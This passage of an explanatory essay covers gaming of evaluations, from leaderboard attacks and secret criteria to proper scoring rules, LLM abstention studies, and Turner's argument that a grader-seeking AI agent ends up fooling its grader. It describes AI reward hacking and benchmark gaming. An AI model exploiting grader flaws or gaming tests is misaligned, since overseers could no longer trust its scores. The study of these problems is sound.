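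In the final stage, the app offered up to 1,000 shillings to anyone whose phone use led it to predict that they were, for example, a high earner or highly intelligent. (Financial regulations prevented the team from making real loans.) The app used the standard formula for some predictions and the robust one for others, and the researchers varied how much they told participants about the formula. Revealing the formula reduced its predictive performance by 23% on average for the standard version and by about 8% for the robust one.

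The difference between 23% and 8% suggests that lenders and governments could publish formulas they now keep secret and lose much less than they fear. But the formulas in this experiment predicted poorly to begin with. Before anyone tried to fool the app, a rule based on three phone habits explained less than 2% of the variation in people's incomes and less than 0.5% of the variation in their intelligence scores.

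## Does hiding, randomising or changing the criteria help?

Even the robust formula in Nairobi predicted about 8% worse once people knew it, so an evaluator may prefer to keep the criteria secret. How well that works depends on whether the evaluator hides the answers, the topics, the weights or the pass mark, and on how easily students can discover them.

### Working out a hidden answer key

Suppose an online test has 20 true/false questions, allows unlimited attempts and reports only the total score. A student who knows nothing answers "true" to everything and scores 12. He then changes the first answer to "false". If his total rises to 13, "false" is right, and if it drops to 11, "true" is right. He does the same for each remaining question, and after 21 attempts he has the whole answer key without learning anything about the subject.

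Machine-learning competitions resemble this test. On Kaggle, a platform that hosts them, participants can repeatedly submit lists of answers for a set of cases, and a public leaderboard shows how accurate each list was. Kaggle uses some of the cases for the leaderboard and the rest for the final ranking, so fitting answers to the leaderboard doesn't win the prize, but it does make the leaderboard misleading. Kaggle also limits how often people can submit, and it rounds the scores. At the time of the research below, it rounded them to five decimal places, which is too fine to hide the effect of a single answer. With 4,000 answers, changing one changes the score by 0.00025.

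*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a faster attack. A participant submits many lists of random answers and keeps the ones that got at least half right. For each question, they choose the answer that most of those lists gave. Each list they keep is very slightly better than chance, and the vote combines these small advantages. By a rough calculation, 400 random lists would be enough to get about 57% of 4,000 leaderboard questions right, while the score on any other questions would stay at 50%. When Blum and Hardt simulated the attack with 4,000 leaderboard answers and 8,000 others, Kaggle's method greatly exaggerated the final list's accuracy. They also prove that the attack still works when reported scores are off by up to 1.6 percentage points, so somewhat coarser rounding wouldn't stop it.

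Their remedy, the Ladder, shows participants a new score only when it beats their previous best by some margin, and otherwise repeats the previous best. If the 20-question test had a margin of three, the student who changes one answer at a time would see 12 after every attempt. Even if he changed several answers at once, he would see at most two new scores, because each has to be at least three points above the last and the maximum is 20.

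The margin therefore limits how much a participant can learn, however many times they submit. Under ordinary scoring, the worst-case error grows with the square root of the number of submissions, so it is ten times as large after 10,000 submissions as after 100. Blum and Hardt prove a limit on the Ladder's error that grows with the cube root of the logarithm of the number of submissions, so the limit is only about 26% larger after 10,000 submissions than after 100.

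The drawback is that participants no longer get an accurate score for every submission, and someone who makes a small but real improvement may see no change. This seems to matter little in practice. When Blum and Hardt applied the Ladder to 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle photo competition, the ranking hardly changed. But that competition had little overfitting, so the test couldn't show how much the Ladder helps.

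A participant can also weaken the Ladder by opening several accounts, each with its own previous best. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of test cases needed to guarantee a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. If someone opens ten accounts, the organiser needs about ten times as many test cases.

### Ten topics, four on the exam

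The Ladder protects the answers, but everyone still knows that the criterion is accuracy. Many examiners also hide which parts of a subject they will test. *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) traces this idea to Jeremy Bentham, who argued in 1830 that civil service candidates would prepare every part of a subject if they couldn't know which part the examiners would choose. In 2004, Bevan and Hood similarly argued for assessing English hospitals less predictably, because hospitals had learned to game a published list of performance indicators.

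Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, examines when it is better to announce what a test will cover. Suppose a course has ten topics, the exam covers four of them, and learning a topic takes effort that the student values at 1. If the examiner chooses the four at random and doesn't announce them, each topic has a 40% chance of being on the exam.

| Value to the student of knowing an examined topic | Topics learned if the examiner says nothing | Topics learned if the examiner announces the four |
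|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 4 |
| 2 | 0 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

If an examined topic is worth 3, learning any topic earns an average of 0.4 × 3 = 1.2, which is more than the effort it takes, so the student learns all ten. If it is worth 2, the average is only 0.8, which is less than the effort, so the student learns nothing. In that case, announcing the four examined topics gets the student to learn those four. Lazear compares this to speeding. If the police can watch only a few roads and the fines are low, hidden patrols may deter nobody, but announced patrols slow people down on the watched roads.

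The examiner could also test more topics. With six on the exam, a value of 2 gives an average of 1.2, and keeping the topics secret works again. But longer exams take more time to write and mark, and Lazear finds that the best policy depends on both the resources needed for monitoring and the effort needed for learning.

He concludes that examiners should announce the exact requirements to people who find learning hard. This advice is difficult to apply to a mixed class. Suppose knowing an examined topic is worth 3 units of effort to a student, and learning a topic takes some students 1 unit and the others 1.5. Without an announcement, the first group learns all ten topics and the second learns none. With one, everyone learns only the four examined topics. The class learns more on average without an announcement if the first group makes up over 40% of it, but the students who struggle most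 learn nothing.

Withholding the topics also works only if students can't guess them, and the American state tests described earlier were repetitive enough for teachers to notice. It depends as well on students preparing by learning the topics that might come up. If the examiner chose at random among ten features that students could fake with 1 unit of effort each, the same calculation would lead them to fake all ten.

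### Tossing a coin over the weights

In the ten-topic example, each student finds all the topics equally hard. Ederer and colleagues study a case where each person finds one of two tasks easier, and the evaluator wants both done but doesn't know which task is easier for whom.

Suppose Eve and Finn each have ten hours to prepare for an algebra paper and a geometry paper. An hour of study adds 6 marks in Eve's algebra or 5 in her geometry, and Finn gains 5 in algebra or 6 in geometry. If the teacher announces that the papers count equally, Eve studies only algebra and Finn only geometry. Giving geometry 1.2 times the weight would make Eve willing to study both, but it would give Finn even more reason to ignore algebra. Letting the students choose their own weights wouldn't help, because each would favour their easier subject. Ederer and colleagues prove that no set of published weights can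 get both kinds of people to work on both tasks, even if people can choose among several sets.

Now suppose the teacher says she will toss a coin after the exams to decide which paper counts. If Eve studies only algebra, she gets 60 or 0, an average of 30. If she splits her time equally, she gets 30 or 25, an average of 27.5. Anyone who dislikes risk will probably give up 2.5 marks on average to avoid a 50% chance of zero, and Finn will reason the same way. In the researchers' version, the task that isn't chosen can still count for something, and people have more reason to balance their work when the two possible sets of weights are more unequal.

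But the coin toss makes the result depend more on luck. Suppose luck moves each mark by about 6 points (the standard deviation). If both papers count equally, good luck on one partly cancels bad luck on the other, and luck moves the average by only about 4.2 points. If only one paper counts, luck moves the result by the full 6. In the model, an employer has to pay higher wages to make up for this extra risk. A school can't usually compensate its students, so they bear the risk.

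Ederer and colleagues find that publishing the weights is better in any of these cases:

- the evaluator knows which task each person finds easier
- people find both tasks equally easy (unless luck affects both results identically)
- people don't mind risk enough to balance their work
- the evaluator doesn't care enough about balance.

They also prove that tossing a coin can beat every published set of weights. This happens when people only slightly prefer one task, or when they strongly dislike risk and luck has little effect on the results. It also happens when averaging the two results would do little to reduce the effect of luck, either because that effect is already small or because luck affects both results alike.

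These comparisons cover only rules that add up weighted marks. Ederer and colleagues acknowledge that a more complicated published rule could give people the same incentives at lower cost, but they leave out such rules as hard to describe and understand. That seems fair for most pay contracts but less so for Eve and Finn, whose teacher could simply count the lower of the two marks. Both students would then have a reason to balance their work, and luck would move the result by about 5 points instead of 6.

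Ederer and colleagues discuss real cases in which people gamed published rules, but these cases are weaker evidence that hiding the rules would help. *U.S. News*, for example, published the weights in its law school rankings. Some schools cut the number of full-time students to raise their median admission scores, and some created jobs for their own graduates to raise their employment figures. The magazine later signalled that it would reveal less about its method.

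### When students guess wrong

Eve knows the teacher will toss a coin, and she knows what each outcome would mean for her. But students facing a secret rule usually have to guess it from the results of people they know. Hardt and colleagues warned that outsiders can often learn a secret rule from its decisions. In Germany, for example, volunteers pooled their data to try to reconstruct the formula used by the credit-scoring company SCHUFA. In *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021) ask what happens when such guesses are nearly right.

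In the earlier class of 100, where students on 51 or more were qualified and nobody would fake more than nine marks, a published pass mark of 60 sorted everyone correctly. Suppose the teacher keeps it secret and the students guess 58. Those on 51 to 57 fake only enough marks to reach 58, those on 58 and 59 see no need to fake, and all nine fail. The guess wrongly treats only two unfaked marks, 58 and 59, as passes, but it changes the results of nine students.

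If the students guess 62 instead, those on 51 and 52 think the pass mark is out of reach and don't try, so they fail. Those on 60 and 61 pass but fake marks they didn't need.

Ghalme and colleagues define the *price of opacity* as the evaluator's error rate when people have to guess the rule minus the error rate when they know it. If they guess 58, the error rate rises from zero to 9%, so the price of opacity is 9 percentage points.

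Secrecy can also reduce the number of mistakes. With a published pass mark of 55, the five unqualified students on 46 to 50 pass. If the teacher keeps the pass mark secret and everyone guesses 53, those five fail, but so do the four qualified students on 51 to 54, which makes four mistakes instead of five.

Anyone whose result changes fails under the secret rule but would have passed under the published one, so one of the two results must be wrong. Secrecy therefore always increases the error rate if the share of results it changes is more than twice the published rule's error rate. When the pass mark is 60 and students guess 58, 9% of results change and the published rule's error rate is zero, so secrecy must increase errors. When the pass mark is 55 and students guess 53, 9% of results also change, but the published rule's error rate is 5%. Because 9% is less than twice 5%, secrecy could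 reduce errors in this case.

The researchers tested this on 20,222 loan applications to Prosper, a website where people lend to each other. They simulated applicants who could alter six features, such as the amount they asked for, and who guessed the lender's rule from other applicants' results. The lender used Hardt's method, which is designed for applicants who know the rule. When applicants had seen few results, secrecy made the lender's decisions about 9 percentage points less accurate. Even when each applicant had seen 4,096 results, far more than a real borrower would see, accuracy was about 4 points lower.

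These losses depend on the lender wrongly expecting applicants to know the rule. If the teacher with the secret pass mark of 60 knew everyone would guess 58, she could lower it to 58. She would then make two mistakes instead of nine, wrongly passing only the students on 49 and 50. Ghalme and colleagues show that an evaluator who can predict people's guesses can learn a good rule much as in the original game, but they consider this setting less realistic.

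The researchers also simulated the applicants' responses, whereas the Nairobi study, in which secrecy helped, had real participants. The results may differ because an error of two marks near a pass mark can change whether someone passes, while a formula that estimates someone's income will usually be off by only a little.

### Telling students part of the rule

An evaluator can disclose only part of its criteria. An employer might tell applicants which programming topics an interview will cover, and a lender might tell them that it ignores collateral. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* gives an example in which partial disclosure works far better than full disclosure.

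Suppose people's qualifications are spread evenly from 0 to 2, and only those at 1.9 or above are qualified. Passing is worth 1, and faking takes effort equal to the distance a person moves, so going from 1.5 to 1.8 takes 0.3. If the evaluator publishes the pass mark, its best pass mark is 2. Everyone above 1 then fakes their way to 2, so the 45% of people between 1 and 1.9 pass wrongly and only 55% of decisions are right.

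Now suppose people initially think there is a 90% chance the pass mark is 1.8 and a 10% chance it is 2. The evaluator sets it at 2 but announces only that it is one or the other. Someone on 1.5 fakes up to 1.8 and stops, because going on to 2 would take another 0.2 of effort for an extra 10% chance of passing. Someone on 1.95 needs only another 0.05 to gain that extra chance, so they go on to 2. Only people who start above 1.9 go on to 2, so every decision is right.

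The evaluator never lies, but it benefits from people's false belief, which it chooses not to correct. If it actually used a pass mark of 1.8 nine times out of ten, that belief would be accurate. Half of all decisions at that mark would then be wrong, and average accuracy would drop back to 55%, the same as for a published pass mark of 2.

A false belief like this is also unlikely to last, because applicants would eventually notice that people on 1.8 always fail. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* describes a 2023 paper by Haghtalab and colleagues about an evaluator who deals with people repeatedly. They assume that people's forecasts of the rule are *calibrated*, so a rule that people give a 90% chance of being used is used about 90% of the time. Under that assumption, the evaluator in the example couldn't keep fooling applicants.

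Finding the best partial disclosure is also difficult. The problem is NP-hard if people can hold any beliefs about the pass mark, but manageable if they think every pass mark in some range is equally likely.

The conclusions about secrecy differ largely because the models rest on different assumptions about what people believe and how they prepare. Eve knows the odds and can protect herself only by doing useful work. The applicants in the Prosper simulation don't know the odds and prepare by faking, and the lender relies on them to fake by the right amount. Partial disclosure works well in the example because people are wrong and the evaluator knows how they are wrong. The noisy test in the last section stopped bad candidates from faking, but they too knew the odds. A teacher who wants to use chance should probably publish the syllabus, explain how she will choose the questions, and keep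 only the choice itself secret.

Changing the criteria every year works only if students can't predict the changes. If a teacher alternates between rewarding length and rewarding quotations, her students will probably spot the pattern within a few years. Choosing between the two at random wouldn't help much, because padding an essay and copying out quotations take so little effort that students would do both. Random changes help more when students would have to learn something to prepare for each possibility.

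### Secrets that some students know

Some students usually find out a secret rule, because they have older siblings who took the same course or parents who can pay a tutor who used to mark the exam. In the example of the ten topics, suppose an examined topic is worth 3 and one student finds out which four will come up. She learns those four and gains 12 for 4 units of effort, while a classmate who doesn't know has to learn all ten to gain the same 12. If an examined topic is worth 2, the student who knows still learns the four topics and gets full marks, but her classmate learns nothing.

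Ghalme and colleagues found the same kind of unfairness in a simulation using their loan data, which included the social network linking Prosper's users. Some creditworthy applicants would have received loans under a published rule but been denied them under a secret one. When applicants had seen few results, this happened to roughly half of the creditworthy ones.

They also followed individual users who learned from the results of people up to two links away. One would have been approved on her honest application, but most of the people she could see had been refused, so she put unnecessary effort into changing it. Another would also have been approved without changes, but the ones she made led the lender to refuse her.

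*Bayesian Strategic Classification* describes a 2022 paper by Bechavod and colleagues on the same problem between groups. If people see results mainly from others like themselves, a group with less information can do worse under the same rule. Publishing the rule removes the better-informed group's advantage, though some people will still find it easier than others to act on it.

### Benchmarks that sample tasks

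Like students, AI developers can choose what to prepare for when they know which tasks a benchmark (a standard test for AI systems) covers. Truong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Evaluation: Incentivizing AI Capability Coverage with Private Benchmarks*, study this when the evaluator doesn't know every task that matters. In their model, developers do get better at the tasks they train for, but they may neglect everything else, even if no test question has leaked.

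Suppose ten tasks matter equally to society, but the evaluator knows about only six. A developer has 60 hours for training, and its performance on each task equals the square root of the hours spent on it. If the evaluator publishes its six tasks, the developer spends ten hours on each, and performance across all ten averages about 1.9. Now suppose the evaluator will draw one task in secret, and the developer thinks it could be any of the ten. The developer spends six hours on each, including the four the evaluator doesn't know about, and the average rises to about 2.4.

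Hiding the criteria works because the developer overestimates what the evaluator knows. Truong and colleagues prove that the loss to society is small when the developer's beliefs about the test are close to what society needs. But a developer who correctly guesses that the evaluator knows only six tasks will train only for those six, even if the test is secret.

Drawing a single task also makes the score very noisy. Grading four tasks instead of one roughly halves the noise, but if the evaluator publishes the tasks after each round, the developer learns four times as fast what the evaluator tends to test. Truong and colleagues derive a limit on the resulting loss that depends on how many tasks the evaluator has revealed relative to how many exist. The limit is loose, and it no longer rules out even the worst possible loss once the number revealed reaches about a third of the number that exist.

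One remedy is to keep changing what the benchmark covers. Replacing old questions with new ones of the same kind prevents memorisation, but developers can still learn which kinds of task come up. The evaluator therefore has to look for neglected tasks, for example through user complaints or audits of the languages and skills the benchmark tests, and include them more often. The faster it does this, the more tasks it can safely reveal in each round.

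The researchers simulated this with data from MMLU-Pro, a large multiple-choice benchmark. They gave the evaluator access to tasks that used only four of eight underlying skills. Without corrections, the loss kept growing over 200 rounds, and it grew faster when the evaluator revealed more tasks per round. With corrections, the loss rose at first and then fell. Random testing worked best when the developer knew about most of the skills and had many tasks to train on.

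These simulations use a mathematical model of a developer, and Truong and colleagues acknowledge that real developers' beliefs about a test are often impossible to measure. Evaluators may also struggle to add tasks quickly enough. HELM, a well-known public collection of benchmarks, added only about 20 in five years, while other researchers produced hundreds a year. Private benchmarks are harder for outsiders to audit, so the public has to trust that the evaluator chose sensible tasks and graded them fairly.

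## Can a fully published rule make honesty the best strategy?

Secrecy, coin tosses and partial disclosure all depend on students not knowing something. But an examiner who asks for probabilities instead of answers can publish the whole scoring rule, and a student's best strategy will still be to write down what she really believes.

### Seventy percent sure

Suppose a test asks students how likely a statement is to be true, and scores each student by the probability she gave to the correct answer. If a student is 70% sure the statement is true and writes 70%, she gets 0.7 when it is true and 0.3 when it is false, an average of 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. If she writes 100%, she gets 1 or 0, an average of 0.70, so a student who knows this rule will always claim to be certain.

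The *quadratic rule*, which goes back to a 1950 paper by Brier, subtracts the square of the error from 1. A student who writes 70% earns 1 − 0.3² = 0.91 if the statement is true and 1 − 0.7² = 0.51 if it is false.

| What she writes | Average under the simple rule | Average under the quadratic rule |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 70% | 0.58 | 0.79 |
| 90% | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| 100% | 0.70 | 0.70 |

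This works for any belief. If she believes p and writes r, her average score is p[1 − (1 − r)²] + (1 − p)[1 − r²], which simplifies to 1 − p(1 − p) − (r − p)². During the exam she can change only the last term, the square of the gap between her report and her belief, which is zero when she reports honestly. But a small lie lowers her average score very little. Writing 75% when she believes 70% lowers it by only 0.0025.

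Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule *proper* if an honest report gives the highest expected score, and *strictly proper* if no other report does as well. There are infinitely many strictly proper rules, and a graph shows how to construct them. The horizontal axis is the student's true belief, and the vertical axis is her expected score. Any fixed report, such as 70%, gives a straight line, because her expected score is the average of the two marks the report can earn, weighted by her belief. We can then draw a curve that bends upwards (a *convex* function) and set the marks so that the line for each report touches the curve where belief equals report. Each line lies below the curve everywhere else, so a dishonest report always lowers her expected score.

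For the quadratic rule, the curve is 1 − p + p². An examiner who prefers another convex curve can draw the tangent at each report and read off the marks at its two ends, one for "true" and one for "false". Conversely, every proper rule comes from some convex curve. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) traces this result, for a finite number of outcomes, to McCarthy in 1956. Savage built on such rules in 1971 for his theory of subjective probability. Hendrickson and Buehler's *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasters* (1971) used convex analysis to generalise McCarthy's result, and Gneiting and Raftery completed it in 2007.

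Ordinary right-or-wrong marking of a true/false question is also proper, but not strictly proper. A student does best by ticking the answer she thinks is more likely, and she gives the same tick whether she is 55% or 95% sure.

### Exams that ask how sure you are

The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti wrote in 1965 that "partial knowledge exists," and he thought examiners could and should detect it. Researchers in Japan, Europe and the United States had reached similar ideas independently. *Admissible Probability Measurement Procedures* (Shuford, Albert and Massengill, 1966) described scoring systems under which any student, however much or little they know, maximises their expected score if and only if they report the probabilities they actually assign to the possible answers.

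Suppose a test has 20 questions with five options each. One student can correctly rule out three options on every question, another can rule out two, and neither can choose among the rest. Under right-or-wrong marking they guess, and average 10 and 6.7 marks. Luck puts the weaker student ahead in about one test in ten. Under a version of the quadratic rule for several options, the stronger student writes 50% for each remaining option and gets 0.75 marks a question, while the weaker one writes a third for each and gets 0.67. Neither has to guess, so the stronger student always scores higher, 15 to 13.3.

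Classroom trials gave mixed results. In 1970, Hambleton, Roberts and Traub found no significant gain from weighted marking of this kind, but in 1973 Patnaik and Traub found that it made scores more internally consistent. Kansup and Hakstian reported in 1975 that students needed special training and much more time. Most methods for measuring partial knowledge also need new instructions, ways of answering and scoring rules, according to *A comparative study of measures of partial knowledge in multiple-choice tests*, which tried seven methods in four subjects.

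Students can also be honest and wrong about how much they know. Someone who sincerely writes 90% but is right only 70% of the time averages 0.75, the same as she would get by writing 50% for everything. If a tutor teaches her to write 70% instead, she gains 0.04 a question without learning any history. Whether that counts as gaming depends on whether the examiner thinks that knowing the limits of one's knowledge is part of the subject, as it probably is for a trainee doctor.

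### Language models that guess

The same problem appears in tests of AI systems. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a leading open model for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different wrong dates. They argue that such confident falsehoods persist partly because most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. A random date has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point, while "I don't know" has none. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined marked answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for admitting uncertainty.

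They propose penalizing wrong answers and stating the penalty in the question. Suppose a right answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses L. A model with probability p of being right averages p − (1 − p)L if it answers, which is above zero only if p is greater than L/(1 + L). To make a model answer only when it is more than t sure, the examiner therefore sets L = t/(1 − t). The penalty is 1 for a threshold of 50%, 3 for 75% and 9 for 90%. (The 2025 paper mistakenly prints 2 for 75%.) India's JEE entrance exam and earlier versions of the American SAT have used similar penalties.

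A threshold shows only whether the model's confidence is above t. The quadratic rule shows more, and it can be built from thresholds. An examiner can set the same threshold without a penalty by giving 1 for a right answer, t for "I don't know" and 0 for a wrong answer. Averaging these scores over every t from 0 to 100% gives the quadratic rule, apart from its scale and a fixed bonus for right answers.

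Kalai and colleagues want the penalty stated because no single model can be best under every unstated penalty, unless it is always right. A cautious model would score higher than a bold one if the penalty for errors turned out to be large, and lower if it turned out to be small. With the penalty stated in the question, one model could do well in both cases by adjusting how often it answers.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tried this on four leading models of the time, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, with 4,326 factual questions. They also tested a simple safeguard, in which the model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. Under ordinary marking, the safeguard reduced errors but also lowered accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. With the penalties stated,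 the safeguard raised the score of every model at every penalty. (When the penalty was zero, a modified version chose the better of the two answers and didn't abstain.)

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge two problems with such a rule. A date that is wrong by a day gets the same penalty as one that is wrong by a century, and a long biography may contain dozens of claims, some true and some false. The right penalty also depends on who is asking and why, so any stated threshold is somewhat arbitrary. They reply that even an arbitrary threshold allows objective marking if everyone can see it. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the 2025 paper, concedes that evaluations don't directly cause hallucinations. The argument relies on developers choosing models by their benchmark scores. That seems likely, but the experiment with the safeguard doesn't test it.

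### Do models respond to the penalty?

A proper rule makes honesty the best strategy for someone who wants a high score and knows their own chances of being right. A language model that reads the rule in a prompt may not behave like such a person. The four leading models abstained more often as the threshold rose, but not enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by never answering.

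Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, found an even weaker response when they varied the penalty for a wrong answer from 0.1 to 100. The models almost never abstained, even when one mistake would cancel a hundred right answers. Wang and colleagues then decided for the models when to abstain, by applying the correct threshold to each model's stated confidence. On Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test, this raised GPT-5-mini's average score at high penalties from −0.54 to −0.09, on a scale that makes different penalties comparable.

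They conclude that models often estimate their uncertainty accurately but fail to act on those estimates. Their results on this test only partly support that, because all ten models still scored below zero after the correction. GPT-4.1-mini's stated confidence, for instance, averaged 91% and differed from its accuracy by an average of 84 percentage points. A model this overconfident needs better confidence estimates as well as a better decision rule.

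The wording of the instructions can matter more than the penalty. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested twelve versions of small open models on short factual questions. At a threshold of 75%, the models abstained on 20% of questions. When Moon added a line telling them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain", they abstained on 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the abstention rate by less than one percentage point. An evaluator who saw only the 91% might think the models were responding to the penalty.

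Without the added line, the models abstained slightly less when the threshold was higher. On about 40% of the questions, one model made a decision that made no sense if its beliefs stayed the same, such as declining to answer at one threshold and answering at a stricter one. Even when Moon gave the models the probability that their answer was right, the threshold barely affected their decisions.

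Training might work better than instructions because it can reward the model for following the rule. Moon trained one model to abstain at thresholds of 50% and 90%, then tested it at other thresholds. It answered 17% of questions at a threshold of 30% but 31% at the stricter 50%. At 75% it answered only 1%, until Moon added "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt, after which it answered more than 90%. Another model did better after the same training, so this result doesn't hold for every model. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes other attempts to train one model for every threshold, and their difficulties.

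*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) trains models to give an answer and a confidence, and rewards them for both. The quadratic rule alone would leave a loophole, because the model also chooses the answer. It could give an answer that it knows is wrong, state 0% confidence and get a perfect score. The reward is therefore the quadratic score plus a point for a correct answer.

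Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer minus the squared error in the stated confidence. An answer with a 70% chance of being right, stated with 70% confidence, earns 0.7 − 0.21 = 0.49 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer stated with 0% confidence earns 0. In general, a model that honestly states its chance p of being right earns p² on average, so it has a reason to look for the answer most likely to be right. Training with this reward reportedly improves both accuracy and confidence estimates, whereas right-or-wrong rewards often make the estimates worse.

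### Honesty without studying

Under the quadratic rule, a student who hasn't opened a book can honestly write 50% for every statement and score 0.75 on each. If studying would make her certain, it would raise her score by 0.25 per statement. That may not be enough to get her to study, even if she answers honestly.

*Optimization of Scoring Rules* (2020) looks for the proper rule that most encourages effort when scores have to stay within fixed limits. Without limits, the examiner could strengthen the incentive simply by multiplying every score by a hundred. If marks must lie between 0 and 1, right-or-wrong marking encourages more effort than the quadratic rule in this example, even though the examiner learns the least from it about a student's confidence. A student who guesses averages 0.5 and one who has learned the answer gets 1, so studying raises the expected mark by 0.5, the most that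 any proper rule can offer here.

Right-or-wrong marking doesn't reward every kind of study. Suppose a student is 80% sure that a statement is true, and an hour's reading will leave her either 95% or 65% sure, with equal probability. She will tick "true" in both cases, so the hour adds nothing to her average score under right-or-wrong marking, but it adds about 0.02 under the quadratic rule.

*Optimal Scoring Rules for Multi-dimensional Effort* (2022) extends the problem to people who divide their effort among several tasks. One approach is to score each task separately, add up the scores and cap the total. But a cap can make lying worthwhile even if each task's rule is proper, so the examiner has to choose the rules and the cap together.

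### Competing for first place

The guarantee of honesty also assumes that the student wants the highest average score, but a student facing a pass mark may care more about passing. If she needs at least 0.95 on the last question to pass, she will fail if she honestly writes 70%, because that answer earns at most 0.91. Claiming certainty gives her a 70% chance of passing.

Prizes for the top rank can also reward dishonest reports. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which one forecaster thinks an event has an 80% chance of happening and her rival thinks 90%. If both report honestly, she wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. If she reports 95% instead, she wins if the event happens, which she thinks has an 80% chance.

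Andrew Landgraf reasoned this way when he won a 2017 Kaggle contest on predicting college basketball games. He modelled what his rivals were likely to submit as well as who would win each game, then searched for the forecasts most likely to win a prize.

*Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2024) shows that forecasters who are already ahead have the opposite incentive, to understate their confidence. Suppose there are nine events, and the best forecaster correctly believes that one outcome of each has a 90% chance, while everyone else reports 50%. If she honestly reports 90%, she wins when at least seven events turn out as she expected, which has a 95% chance. If she reports 70% instead, her average score is worse, but she needs only six events to turn out as she expected, so her chance of winning rises to 99%.

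Monroe and colleagues prove that this problem can persist over a large number of events, contrary to what many people assumed. In the same example with 32 events, writing 70% still gives her a better chance of winning than honesty does, but by less than a tenth of a percentage point. They also find that two forecasters will report roughly what they believe if both have a chance of winning and are unsure enough about each other's forecasts and the outcomes.

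Witkowski and colleagues prove that no competition can make honesty strictly best for everyone unless chance helps to decide the winner. They propose a lottery in which a forecaster's chance of winning depends on how far her score exceeds the average of the others. Honesty is then her best strategy because her chance of winning rises linearly with her own proper score. With two forecasters, each could start with a 50% chance, with half the difference between their scores added to the higher scorer's chance and subtracted from the other's.

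In the example with beliefs of 80% and 90%, the first forecaster would have a 48.5% chance of the prize if the event happened and a 58.5% chance if it didn't. Few people would enter a contest so close to a coin toss. If the organizer instead holds a separate lottery for each event and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries, the best forecaster will almost surely win when there are enough events. But this guarantees honesty only if learning about one event doesn't change what people believe about the others.

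### When there is no answer key

All of these rules require checking the report against the truth. A weather forecast can be checked the next day, but a student who marks a classmate's essay may never find out how good it really was. *Peer prediction* methods instead compare the student's report with someone else's.

Suppose half of all essays are good, and two students independently judge each essay, each being right 80% of the time. If one student thinks an essay is good, the chance that the other agrees is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. A teacher who rewards agreement therefore makes honesty the best strategy for each student if the other is honest.

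But the two students can do better by agreeing beforehand to call every essay good, so that they always match. The teacher can discourage this by subtracting how often their verdicts match on *different* essays. Students who call everything good now score 1 − 1 = 0, while honest ones score 0.68 − 0.5 = 0.18. The students could still agree to call an essay good whenever it is longer than average. If half the essays are, they would score 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 without reading any of them.

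## Does an agent that aims at the grade end up fooling the grader?

The students who call every long essay good have found a strategy that scores higher under their teacher's formula than honest marking does. An agent that cared only about its score would look for such strategies. The AI alignment researcher Alex Turner argues that it is therefore a mistake to build an AI system that aims for a grader's approval, however good the grader is.

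Turner argues that a company can use grades to train a system without producing one that wants high grades, much as praising a child for tidying may lead the child to like tidy rooms. He illustrates the difference with a mother who wants her son to take school seriously. In one version, the boy comes to care about working hard, and in the other, about doing whatever his mother would judge to be hard work. The two boys behave alike at first. But the mother has a crush on the gym teacher and, without noticing, thinks better of any plan that involves the gym. As the second boy gets cleverer, he exploits this bias by working less and spending more time in the gym.

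### Four premises

The argument needs four things to be true:

1. The agent searches for the plan that its grader rates highest.
2. The grader overrates some of the possible plans.
3. The search is strong enough to find one of those plans.
4. That plan gets a higher rating than the best honest plan.

The first premise is true by definition of the agents Turner has in mind, but this limits the argument to those agents. Someone who thinks of five ways to spend Saturday with his brother and picks the one that sounds most fun is grading plans, but he isn't searching for the most fun-sounding plan possible. Turner doesn't object to choosing plans this way.

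When plans are long, a grader is almost certain to misjudge some of them. If a plan has 20 steps with ten options at each, there are 10²⁰ possible plans, and a grader that is wrong about only one in a billion is still wrong about 100 billion of them. A grader that accepts one known plan and rejects everything else makes no mistakes, but the evaluator must already know the answer. A program that checks formal proofs avoids this problem because it can recognise a correct proof that nobody had thought of, but few tasks outside mathematics have a comparable checker.

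Critics have mostly questioned how strong the search would be, since real agents, like people, consider a handful of plans and not all 10²⁰. Turner agrees, and thinks a sensible agent would avoid plans likely to fool it. But a chess grandmaster may consider only three moves because years of practice have selected those three from all the legal ones. Similarly, if training has favoured plans that fool the grader, even a short list may include one.

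The fourth premise is easy to overlook. A grader can make many mistakes and still do its job if the agent can't find one that would earn it a higher grade than honest work. Capping the marks might help, because a trick can't outscore an honest plan that earns the maximum. Turner suspects that many bad plans would earn the maximum too, so the agent would have no reason to prefer the good ones.

### Can the grader keep up?

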